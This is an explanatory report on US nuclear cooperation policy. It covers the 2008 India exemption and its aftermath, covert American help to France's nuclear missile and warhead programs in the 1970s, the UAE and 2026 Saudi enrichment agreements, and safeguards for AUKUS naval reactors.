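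Fuel, which India needed most, came much sooner. The United States had done most of the diplomatic work, but other countries made the sales. France signed a nuclear agreement with India within four weeks of the waiver, and the French company Areva supplied 300 tons of uranium. Kazakhstan and Russia also sold India fuel, and Canada, which had cut India off after the 1974 test, signed an agreement in 2010.

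India placed the 14 reactors under safeguards by its 2014 deadline, and its Additional Protocol took effect that year. Inspectors now see more of India's nuclear industry than they did before the deal, but they still see nothing of its main weapons facilities, and India continues to produce bomb material. Independent estimates put its arsenal at about 180 warheads in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2008. Pakistan's arsenal also grew over that period without access to a comparable fuel market, so it is unclear how much the deal contributed to India's increase.

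Supporters in Washington had also hoped that the agreement would make India a counterweight to China. India and the United States did become much closer. India has bought more than $20 billion of American arms since 2008, signed agreements on military logistics and communications, and joined the United States, Japan and Australia in the group known as the Quad. The nuclear dispute had soured relations for three decades, so settling it probably helped. But India also had reasons to worry about China, especially after a deadly clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their border in 2020.

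India has not become a U.S. ally. It kept buying Russian weapons and greatly increased its purchases of Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, with half of that rate imposed as a penalty for buying Russian oil. The nuclear agreement made cooperation easier but gave Washington little control over India's other choices.

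### Precedent, Pakistan and China

Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked in 1980 whether other countries would have a right to exemptions if India received its fuel. Glenn said that if the shipment went ahead, Congress should consider admitting in the law that it was deciding case by case. Critics of the 2008 exemption similarly argued that most states had accepted full-scope safeguards and given up nuclear weapons partly in return for civilian technology, while India got the technology and kept its weapons. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had given up more for similar access.

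Defenders replied that the old policy had failed and that India would never disarm to buy reactors. They also pointed to its export record, which was much better than Pakistan's after the Khan affair. These are reasonable arguments for treating India and Pakistan differently, but they are a weaker defense of the terms, because Bush stopped demanding a halt to the production of bomb material before he knew what India would concede for access to the world market.

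Pakistan asked for a similar agreement and Washington refused. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, arguing that India can now import fuel and save its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan had long opposed a treaty that would leave India with a larger stockpile, so it might have blocked the talks anyway, but the exemption strengthened its argument.

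China sold more reactors to Pakistan after the 2008 exemption. It had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after building one reactor for Pakistan and agreeing to build a second. From 2010 it went ahead with two more at the same site, Chashma, and later built two larger ones near Karachi. The United States objected that the group's rules prohibited new sales to a country without full-scope safeguards. China answered that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the new reactors. China might have made the sales even without the Indian exemption, since the two countries had cooperated for decades, but the United States was in a poor position to insist on the rule because it had just persuaded the group to waive it for India.

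No other state has received an exemption like India's, so the general collapse of the rules that some critics feared has not happened. The exemption did not make India a member of the suppliers' group. President Obama promised in 2010 to support its full membership, and India formally applied in 2016, a few days before Pakistan. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members must belong to the NPT. The group decides by consensus, as Kissinger had promised France, so China's objection was enough to keep India out.

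## Secret American help for the French weapons program

While Henry Kissinger was persuading France to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, he was overseeing secret American help for French nuclear missiles. The United States had refused such help for most of the 1960s. President Nixon approved it in 1970, and President Ford expanded it in 1975. The political scientist Richard Ullman described the assistance publicly in a 1989 article, *The Covert French Connection*. In 2011 the Wilson Center published *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program*, a collection of more than fifty declassified documents introduced by William Burr.

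### Opposition in the 1960s

France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force that no other government could control. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson thought the United States was more likely to be drawn into a nuclear war if more states had nuclear weapons. American officials also feared that a French arsenal would lead the Germans to seek their own, according to DefenceTalk.

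In April 1964, Johnson's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* barred help that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and strategic missiles. The ban covered equipment, joint research and contacts between companies. It exempted countries that assigned their nuclear forces to NATO and followed its targeting plans unless "supreme national interests" were at stake. De Gaulle would not accept such terms, although Britain had.

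Officials still had to decide what counted as significant help. France had asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 defense agreement, and American companies wanted to sell France two computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk recommended supplying the uranium because he thought it would make little difference to the French weapons program and that refusing would break an American commitment. He was undecided about the computers. The Johnson administration later told France that it could not buy advanced American computers for designing nuclear weapons.

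### Nixon's change of policy

Nixon began reconsidering US policy toward France within three months of taking office. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 47* (1969), dated 21 April, called for options on military relations with France, including nuclear weapons cooperation. De Gaulle resigned a week later, which made cooperation easier.

Tertrais describes Nixon's reasoning as practical. The United States had failed to stop the French program, so it might as well gain some influence over it. A better French force would strengthen Western deterrence of the Soviet Union, and cooperation would help Washington learn more about French weapons and tie France more closely to the West. Nixon was also less committed to nonproliferation than his predecessors, as he had shown by tolerating Israel's program.

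A second study order, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 100* (1970), covered French requests for missile help and looser computer rules. Kissinger gave the agencies two weeks and strictly limited who could take part. Nixon then approved two programs, one on missiles and one on nuclear safety, and the help expanded in stages.

| Approved | Subjects | Main limits |
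|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Reliability and operation of existing missiles; nuclear safety | No help with the next generation of missiles |
| March 1973 | Simulators that reproduce the effects of nuclear explosions; general methods of protecting missiles from those effects; Soviet missile defenses | Small simulators only; interim approval |
| June 1975 | The new M-4 submarine missile; decoys; quieter submarines; underground testing | No secret warhead design data; no independently targeted warheads; no French bombs tested in Nevada |

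The early missile work dealt with ordinary engineering problems. John Foster, who had run the Pentagon's research program, reviewed it for French officials in August 1973. According to the White House record, the Americans had helped bond rocket propellant to its casing, stop corrosion in high-pressure nitrogen tanks and reduce the risk of an accidental launch. They had also worked on unreliable gyroscopes. A missile submarine with a drifting gyroscope had to surface and check its position against the stars, which made it much easier to find.

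The safety talks started later than the missile talks because officials first had to brief the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters in Congress. In early 1973, Laird reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that the two countries had held two safety conferences and that France was now asking for more, including information on Soviet missile defenses and on decoys that could confuse them. Laird proposed a limited expansion, and in March Kissinger passed on Nixon's approval.

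Nixon went further on 1 June 1973, when he met President Georges Pompidou in Iceland and offered to help the French nuclear program. He said the offer carried no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of American diplomatic records. French officials then began asking for advice on warheads.

### How negative guidance worked

The Atomic Energy Act restricts the sharing of "Restricted Data", which includes secret information about nuclear weapon design. To share it with an ally, the president had to determine that this posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense. That case would have been awkward to make for France, which had left NATO's military command in 1966. A formal program of warhead cooperation also required congressional approval.

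Kissinger suggested a way around this when he met the French defense minister, Robert Galley, in California on 31 August 1973. The Americans could not always give France information, he said, but they could criticize French work and say, "That's the wrong way." He compared the arrangement to a seminar. Officials called it "negative guidance".

Galley explained the following month how this could help. French scientists were considering three designs for a warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. If they had to develop and test all three, they could spend years on designs that American scientists already knew to be poor. Under negative guidance, the French would present the designs and the Americans would say which ones to drop. The French would still do their own design work, without receiving American blueprints.

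The legal distinction was thin, because an American who rejects two of three designs has told the French which one to use, and may be relying on secret American test data to do so. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Galley that negative guidance was probably lawful but "a delicate matter". Scowcroft warned Kissinger in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that the Pentagon was reluctant to proceed without a formal presidential determination. He added that warhead advice was France's most urgent need and would save it the most time and money. Tertrais thinks the American help may have violated the spirit of the law, and at times its letter.

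The extent of the warhead advice France received is harder to establish. Ullman reported that American officials did give negative guidance, and the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned it in his 1991 memoirs. Tertrais reads the declassified documents as confirming it. But in the records from 1973 to 1975, American officials repeatedly postponed the advice on warheads. According to the White House, Kissinger told Ford in early 1975 that warhead guidance was "difficult" and that they could leave it until last. There is no public evidence that Washington gave France a complete warhead design.

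### Who knew

Kissinger kept the program out of normal diplomatic channels. He told Galley that he was supervising it as the president's assistant and not through the State Department, even though Nixon had just chosen him as secretary of state. The Pentagon carried out most of the exchanges, and Schlesinger said it would keep only one file, in the office of his military assistant, General John Wickham. Others at the main meetings included Foster, Kissinger's aides Brent Scowcroft and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, and Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the CIA, who interpreted.

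Galley promised that only two or three French specialists would deal with the Americans on each subject. They would present the American advice to their colleagues as conclusions from France's own tests. Secrecy was easier to keep for warheads than for missiles, which involved many more engineers. In 1975 the two governments were still looking for a cover story for the missile talks. American officials considered saying that the talks were about tactical missiles, but thought this "a very thin disguise".

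Congress learned about only part of the American help. In August 1973 Kissinger planned to tell a few members that France might use American facilities for underground tests, without mentioning the other subjects. He preferred to stay within limits that did not require congressional approval because, he said, "This is a bad year." The Watergate scandal was weakening Nixon.

Ford followed a similar approach. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger ordered officials to inform the joint committee about the expanded program on safety and underground testing. Ford authorized the more sensitive missile program separately, in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, and did not tell officials to inform the committee. Schlesinger planned to extend the missile program by letter, without a new formal agreement.

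France also wanted to keep the program secret from Britain. Kissinger advised Ford in early 1975 that he could tell the British about talks on protecting missiles and on command and control. Tertrais concludes that the United States kept Britain informed even though it had apparently promised France not to.

### Ford's limits and how they weakened

Ford agreed to expand the program when he met Giscard in Martinique in December 1974. The French sent a long list of requests the next month. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger recommended declining the items that would need congressional approval, such as warhead design and tests of French bombs in Nevada.

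Ford's order of June 1975 also allowed help with missiles that release several warheads over one target area, which makes them harder to intercept, but not with more complex missiles that can send each warhead to a different target. Kissinger had warned Galley in 1973 that giving France independently targeted warheads would affect American relations with the Soviet Union.

One of Ford's other restrictions began to weaken within three months. He had forbidden the Pentagon to expose French materials to nuclear explosions in Nevada, but it had already accepted samples from the French, expecting to test them. The samples came from re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed including the samples in an October test without telling France. They admitted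 that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon official might pass on the result, since the French needed to know only whether the materials had survived.

Kissinger approved the test on condition that France learned nothing. But by May 1976, the Pentagon listed the testing of re-entry vehicle material among its current programs with France, and Ford intended to tell Giscard about a test of nuclear materials.

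The 1964 restrictions remained in force elsewhere in the government. By mid-1975 France had ordered an advanced American computer for its weapons design program through a French affiliate of the manufacturer, Control Data Corporation. It did so partly because Kissinger had indicated that Washington would consider the request sympathetically. Export officials balked because Johnson's order still prohibited the sale. IBM also objected, because it had repeatedly been told it could not sell France such machines. Kissinger rejected a draft order that would have allowed the export of one computer, and the request was still before Ford the following spring.

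### Deterrence, leverage and division

Kissinger gave different reasons to different people. He told Galley that a strong France was in America's interest. Two weeks earlier he had told Schlesinger and Foster that the project was "a totally cynical exercise" and that they should give the French only "tidbits". He was in a dispute with European governments over their relations with Washington and wanted to use France to "break their unity". According to the Office of the Historian, he also thought Britain might cooperate more if it knew Washington had another option.

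A wish to strengthen the French deterrent fits the record better than a wish to divide Europe. The latter helps to explain Kissinger's tactics in 1973, but not the policy as a whole, because Nixon had approved the missile program three years earlier and Ford expanded it after that year's dispute had eased. Much of the help was meant to make French missiles more reliable, more likely to survive a Soviet attack and better able to get through Soviet defenses. Even in the "cynical" conversation, Kissinger said that if France was going to build a deterrent, "it ought to be good." He feared that a failed program would bring a neutralist government to power in Paris.

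Officials also tried to use the assistance as leverage. In March 1974 the Pentagon froze new initiatives and slowed existing work after France opposed American plans at an energy conference in Washington. France still stayed out of the International Energy Agency, which the United States helped found that November. When Ford resumed cooperation, Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" to keep control, and Schlesinger agreed to spread the help over at least a year.

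The clearest return for the United States was financial. In late 1974 France offered $100 million to settle an American claim for the cost of moving troops out of the country after de Gaulle expelled them. Laird had wanted progress on this claim to accompany any expansion of the missile program, though without an explicit bargain. The claim and the program did advance together, but the records do not prove that one caused the other.

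American leverage over French nuclear exports was less effective. In September 1975 some officials wanted to link the computer sale to France's position in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer would not be enough leverage. In March 1976 Kissinger asked France to reconsider selling a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. According to the Office of the Historian, the French foreign minister refused and complained of a "campaign against our nuclear exports". The United States was thus helping France improve its arsenal while France rejected one of Washington's main nonproliferation requests. France did not abandon the sale until 1978.

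In May 1976, Rumsfeld questioned the program in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*. He estimated that American help could save France as much as three to five years and considerable expense. He worried that France might use nuclear weapons early in a war, and that Communists might enter its government and gain access to American secrets. Kissinger dismissed the memorandum as Rumsfeld's attempt to protect himself. Ford allowed a review but continued the cooperation, and historians have found no final version of the review.

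Rumsfeld's estimate does not measure what France gained. In 1973 Galley hoped American help would let France build by 1978 or 1979 the weapons it otherwise expected in 1984. But the M-4, France's first submarine missile with multiple warheads, did not enter service until 1985, though it might have arrived even later without the help.

### Britain's formal agreements

Britain received much more help than France, under formal agreements. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, and the two governments signed a defense agreement allowing them to exchange weapon designs and, from 1959, nuclear materials. In 1963 the United States agreed to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles. Britain built its own warheads for them and assigned the force to NATO. Washington still debated each extension of this help. *Nixon. NSSM. Box H-182* (2021), an archival summary, records a 1971 British briefing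 to American officials on a Polaris upgrade, and skepticism in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about cooperation with Britain. *Pages 24-25 from Nixon. NSSM. Box H-182* (2023) reports a CIA warning that helping with a British project could strain relations with France and complicate Britain's entry into the European Community. Galley told Schlesinger that France had rejected the British course of buying American missiles because it wanted to make everything it needed for its defense.

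### France's status under the NPT

France's legal position was much stronger than that of Israel, India or Pakistan. The NPT counted France as a nuclear-weapon state even though it did not join until 1992, so the treaty's ban on assistance did not apply to American help. According to the White House, Giscard told Ford in December 1974 that France would stay outside the treaty but follow its rules.

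Tertrais rejects a close comparison with the nuclear partnership that the United States and India announced in 2005, because India is outside the NPT and is not a formal American ally. But he sees a similar logic in the two decisions, since in each case Washington had failed to prevent a nuclear program and then chose to cooperate with the country that had built it. In 1985 the United States and France amended a 1961 agreement to bring their nuclear exchanges into line with American law. They updated it in 1996 as both prepared for a ban on nuclear testing.

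## Enrichment terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have no known weapons programs. Both wanted power reactors, so the United States could set its terms before either country had the means to make bomb material. In most of the earlier cases, the United States was responding to a nuclear program that had already begun. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, but the agreement Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 could lead to an American-built enrichment plant on Saudi soil.

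### What the law requires and what Washington adds

A country that wants American reactors or fuel must first accept nine conditions in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (Arms Control Association, 2026). It must keep everything it receives under safeguards permanently, guard it against theft and use none of it for weapons or any other military purpose. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The country needs American consent to transfer, enrich or reprocess the material it receives. If it tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

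These consent rights cover only American material and equipment, and whatever the buyer produces with them. A country with its own uranium and centrifuges could still enrich without American consent. The gold standard rules out enrichment and reprocessing whatever the source of the material. But it is a policy choice, as Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* points out, so a president can demand it from one country and drop it for another.

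Most partners have received looser terms. The Carnegie Endowment counted 26 agreements in place in September 2026, and only those with the UAE and Taiwan met the gold standard. Vietnam's agreement stated in a nonbinding preamble that the country did not intend to enrich or reprocess. Congress let the agreement take effect in 2014, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. American officials pressed Jordan and Saudi Arabia for stricter terms because they were more worried about proliferation in the Middle East.

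### How Congress reviews an agreement

The president sends Congress the text with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions. Part of the statement is classified. The foreign affairs committees have 30 days to study the agreement, and the full Congress then has another 60. Only days of "continuous session" count, so long recesses extend the review.

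An ordinary agreement takes effect unless its opponents can override a presidential veto. If every member votes, an override requires 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can save an agreement that everyone else in Congress opposes. Before 1985, the two houses could block an agreement without the president's signature. Congress changed the procedure after the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983.

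Congress can also let an agreement take effect but restrict what happens under it. It did this with China in 1985, barring nuclear exports until the president certified that China was meeting nonproliferation conditions. President Clinton did not certify this until 1998. But a law that imposes conditions needs the president's signature too, unless Congress overrides a veto.

### What the UAE gave up and received

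The UAE announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and the 2009 agreement made this promise binding. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American companies could export reactors or fuel to it. It had good reason to reassure Congress, because A.Q. Khan's network had run its shipments through Dubai and some lawmakers doubted Emirati export controls.

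In December 2009, the month the 123 agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium led by the state utility KEPCO to build four reactors at Barakah. The project depended on the agreement because the Korean design included American technology. The American company Westinghouse received part of the work. The UAE now gets 25 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*.

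The UAE also protected itself against being the only country in the region to accept such terms. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favorable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another state in the region gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The United States would have to agree to any change and submit it to Congress, so the clause does not automatically release the UAE from its promise.

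### The enrichment clauses in the Saudi agreement

Talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade, mainly because Riyadh would not give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Senator Edward Markey that would have required both commitments. As secretary of state, he co-signed the memorandum recommending an agreement without either. The two countries' energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026.

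The text says that uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a joint study, so it does not itself give Saudi Arabia permission to enrich. This contradicts Nuclear Engineering International's report that President Trump gave consent in advance. The two-year study is to begin as soon as the agreement takes effect. It will examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense, which American technologies could be used in Saudi Arabia, how the IAEA could inspect them and what proliferation risks they carry.

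If the two governments go ahead, the plant could at first enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent uranium-235, enough for ordinary power reactors. A second study could raise the limit to just under 20 percent, for the fuel some newer reactors need. Material at that level is much closer to weapons grade. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant must remove about 860 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5 percent, about 965 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach weapons grade at 90 percent.

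Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuge technology. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the agreement contains no such terms. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it has no experience of keeping the technology in such a plant secret from the host country. Saudi regulators might need technical information to license the plant, and the Saudi government could seize it if relations broke down.

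*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study is negative, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. If the report is correct, an American refusal would delay a Saudi plant but not rule one out.

### Inspections only where Americans are involved

Under a 2020 defense law, a president who wants a 123 agreement with a country that lacks an Additional Protocol must first send Congress a report justifying the omission. The Trump administration sent such a report in November 2025. This appears to be the first use of the procedure, since the Philippines and Singapore, which signed agreements in 2023 and 2024, already had Additional Protocols.

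The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, and its board must approve the agreement before nuclear cooperation can begin. The agreement applies to "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could visit these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and could take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would also have to give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel production.

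These are real additions to Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards, but they do little to help inspectors find a secret program. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to vote against the deal, the Arms Control Association notes that the bilateral agreement would not cover uranium mines, or centrifuge workshops that contain no nuclear material. It also would not guarantee access to undeclared sites. If satellite images showed a suspicious building 50 kilometers from an American-run plant, inspectors could ask to visit it under the Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia would have to let them in. Under the bilateral agreement, an unresolved question leads only to consultations. The IAEA can request a special inspection under any comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it has rarely done so.

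The administration's own assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near the Saudi town of al-Uyaynah, which Saudi Arabia declined to comment on. There is no evidence that the country has violated the NPT. But it did not replace its outdated safeguards arrangement, meant for states with almost no nuclear material, until 2024.

The bilateral agreement may also conflict with the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 2011 the group has required buyers of enrichment technology to have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". The administration could argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies, because the IAEA will carry it out and its board must approve it. However, the guidelines give as their example a regional accounting system, like the one that covers all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil.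 The public part of the administration's assessment does not address the question.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Barred | Possible after a study and written agreement |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Extra inspections at joint sites only |
| Reactor suppliers | No commitment to buy American | List of "qualified suppliers" agreed with Washington |
| Classified side letters | None known | Two |
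| Recognition of Israel | Not required | Not in the text, but demanded by Trump |

### Side letters, the Abraham Accords and the Senate

Congress has received two classified letters on how the United States and Saudi Arabia will carry out their agreement. One reportedly covers the preference for American suppliers. The letters may also contain the black-box terms and the ten-year provision, so outsiders cannot fully judge what the two governments have promised each other.

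On 23 July, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE and Bahrain recognized Israel. Neither the agreement's text nor Trump's formal approval a week earlier included this condition. Saudi Arabia has long said it will recognize Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state. Saudi sources rejected Trump's demand, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*.

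The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, still without the condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives the date as 24 July, but the Congressional Record records that the documents arrived on 27 August, which supports the later date. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October.

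The agreement had not entered into force by 8 December 2026. WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 14 December as the planned date. The two governments must also exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they have met the requirements. Trump could therefore delay the agreement after the review ends to enforce his demand about Israel. He could also withhold the written consent that enrichment requires.

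The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up Merkley's resolution. Some Republicans had doubts about the agreement, but in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Zengerle (2026) thought the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses. Trump would almost certainly veto it if it did. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January. The new Congress could still try to restrict exports, as Congress did with China. In Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026), the former State Department official Robert Einhorn favors a middle course.

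### Influence, sales and rival suppliers

Supporters argue that the agreement gives Washington influence over a program that Saudi Arabia could pursue anyway. The NPT allows the kingdom to enrich under ordinary safeguards, and without a 123 agreement the United States would have no consent rights over the work. The Heritage Foundation's *Navigating the Rough Terrain of a U.S.–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* similarly argued in 2018 that the gold standard is often counterproductive, because Washington could lose the other nonproliferation commitments in an agreement by insisting on it. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration claimed in its report to Congress that American involvement would make the Saudi program more transparent.

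This is a good argument for having some agreement, but a weaker one for these terms. The United States would have influence only over the joint activities, and Saudi Arabia could learn about enrichment from the study and the plant. The United States also found at Tarapur that a supplier loses much of its leverage once the buyer has another source.

The commercial case is weaker. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". But Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its two planned large reactors at Duwaiheen from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and from no American one. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list, and one of the side letters reportedly lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign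 companies that offer better terms. American reactors also tend to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or Korean ones. In 2008 the Bush administration predicted large reactor sales to India, and none has followed. American companies may earn more by supplying parts and technology for a Korean plant, as Westinghouse did in the UAE.

Supporters also warn that Russia or China will step in if the United States does not. This is plausible for reactors, since both have already bid, but less so for enrichment. Neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia's state company Rosatom also has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel, since it prefers to sell them fuel for the life of its reactors. But China sold reactors to Pakistan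 despite American objections that this broke the group's rules, so its membership is not fully reassuring.

### Saudi threats and the precedent

In March 2018 Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible." The foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran got a working weapon. Critics argue that the United States should not help such a government acquire the technology to make bomb material.

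In its assessment, the administration calls the crown prince's statements "concerning" but responds that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The threat was also conditional on Iran getting a bomb, and the crown prince may have meant it to make Washington press Iran harder. Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, considers the safeguards sufficient, although he said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. None of this explains why Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol, which would not prevent it from enriching and would make its assurances more credible. Because the threat depends on what Iran does, Washington has limited control over whether Saudi Arabia acts on it.

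The other main objection is that more countries will ask for the same terms. The UAE has a written basis for doing so, and South Korea is already negotiating with Washington over its own enrichment program. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, warned that the agreement would make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment, over which the United States has gone to war. Iran resisted that demand long before July 2026, but it can now point out that Washington is considering an enrichment plant for Saudi Arabia, Iran's regional rival, under weaker inspections than Iran accepted in 2015.

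Defenders can answer that the gold standard was never a general rule, since only two of 26 agreements meet it, and that Washington has always judged each buyer separately. This argument is reasonable for enrichment, which the United States could still refuse after the study. It is weaker for the Additional Protocol, which the United States has promoted to all countries since the 1990s and which Trump urged every country to adopt in 2020. The Saudi agreement drops the request to adopt it, whatever the study concludes.

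## Naval reactor transfers: Australia and South Korea

The United States has promised nuclear-powered submarines to Australia and approved South Korea's plan to build its own. Both countries are American allies and NPT members without nuclear weapons, and until now only states with nuclear weapons have operated such submarines. Ordinary 123 agreements exclude military uses, so transferring submarine reactors requires a separate agreement.

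### What paragraph 14 allows

According to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2023), the committee that drafted the standard safeguards agreement had to decide how inspectors should treat nuclear material in non-explosive military uses, which the NPT does not forbid. It addressed this in paragraph 14, which became Article 14 of many countries' own agreements.

Under the IAEA's standard text, the state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes and that it will not make explosives from it while safeguards are suspended. They then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures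 and reporting. The agency does not approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it.

A state could therefore lawfully hold bomb material that inspectors cannot measure. If it secretly turned that material into weapons, it would violate the NPT, but the IAEA might find out late.

The risk is greatest with American and British designs, because their naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, which allows a compact reactor to last the life of the submarine. France uses low-enriched uranium and refuels its submarines about every ten years. No country has completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Canada planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 but canceled it two years later.

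### What Australia is to receive

Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Australia is to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones, which will carry only conventional weapons. Under the plan published in March 2023, American and British submarines will begin rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027. Australia will buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option on two more, and then build a new class designed with Britain for delivery from the early 2040s.

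Congress has authorized the first three sales of Virginia-class submarines to Australia. At least 270 days before each transfer, the president must certify that it will not degrade the US Navy's undersea capabilities.

Australia will receive the reactors as complete, welded units that never need refueling, according to *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026). In 2023 it pledged not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make reactor fuel for the program. It will have to store the reactors' used fuel itself.

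The naval propulsion agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States took effect on 17 January 2025. It forbids Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement with the IAEA. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reported in June that negotiators of this arrangement were still discussing how to define the "material balance area", the unit within which inspectors compare the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Inspectors had already visited relevant sites under Australia's Additional Protocol and taken environmental samples.

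### The fuel in bomb equivalents

The amount of uranium in each reactor is classified, but outside analysts often assume about 500 kilograms. At 93 percent enrichment, that would contain 465 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing by the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms gives about 19 bomb equivalents per submarine, or roughly 150 for the fleet of eight. If each reactor instead held 400 or 600 kilograms, the fleet total would be about 120 or 180.

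A skilled designer might need less material for each bomb. At 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per bomb, an unofficial estimate, the same eight reactors would hold enough for about 330 bombs. One reactor would contain almost twice as many significant quantities as the Iranian stockpile that the IAEA cannot verify.

These totals assume fresh fuel in all eight submarines at once. In practice the submarines would arrive over decades, some of the American ones would be second-hand, and their reactors would use up uranium-235 as they ran. But the used fuel would still be highly enriched.

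### China's objection

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the agenda of the IAEA's board. It objects to two nuclear-weapon states giving weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. It also wants all the agency's members to help decide the terms of inspection, and says both the board and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, should approve any arrangement.

In their reply, the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the partners argue that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, that the treaty allows transfers of nuclear material at any enrichment level if it is not for weapons, and that each state may negotiate its safeguards with the IAEA in confidence. They also promise that the finished arrangement will go to the IAEA's board "for appropriate action".

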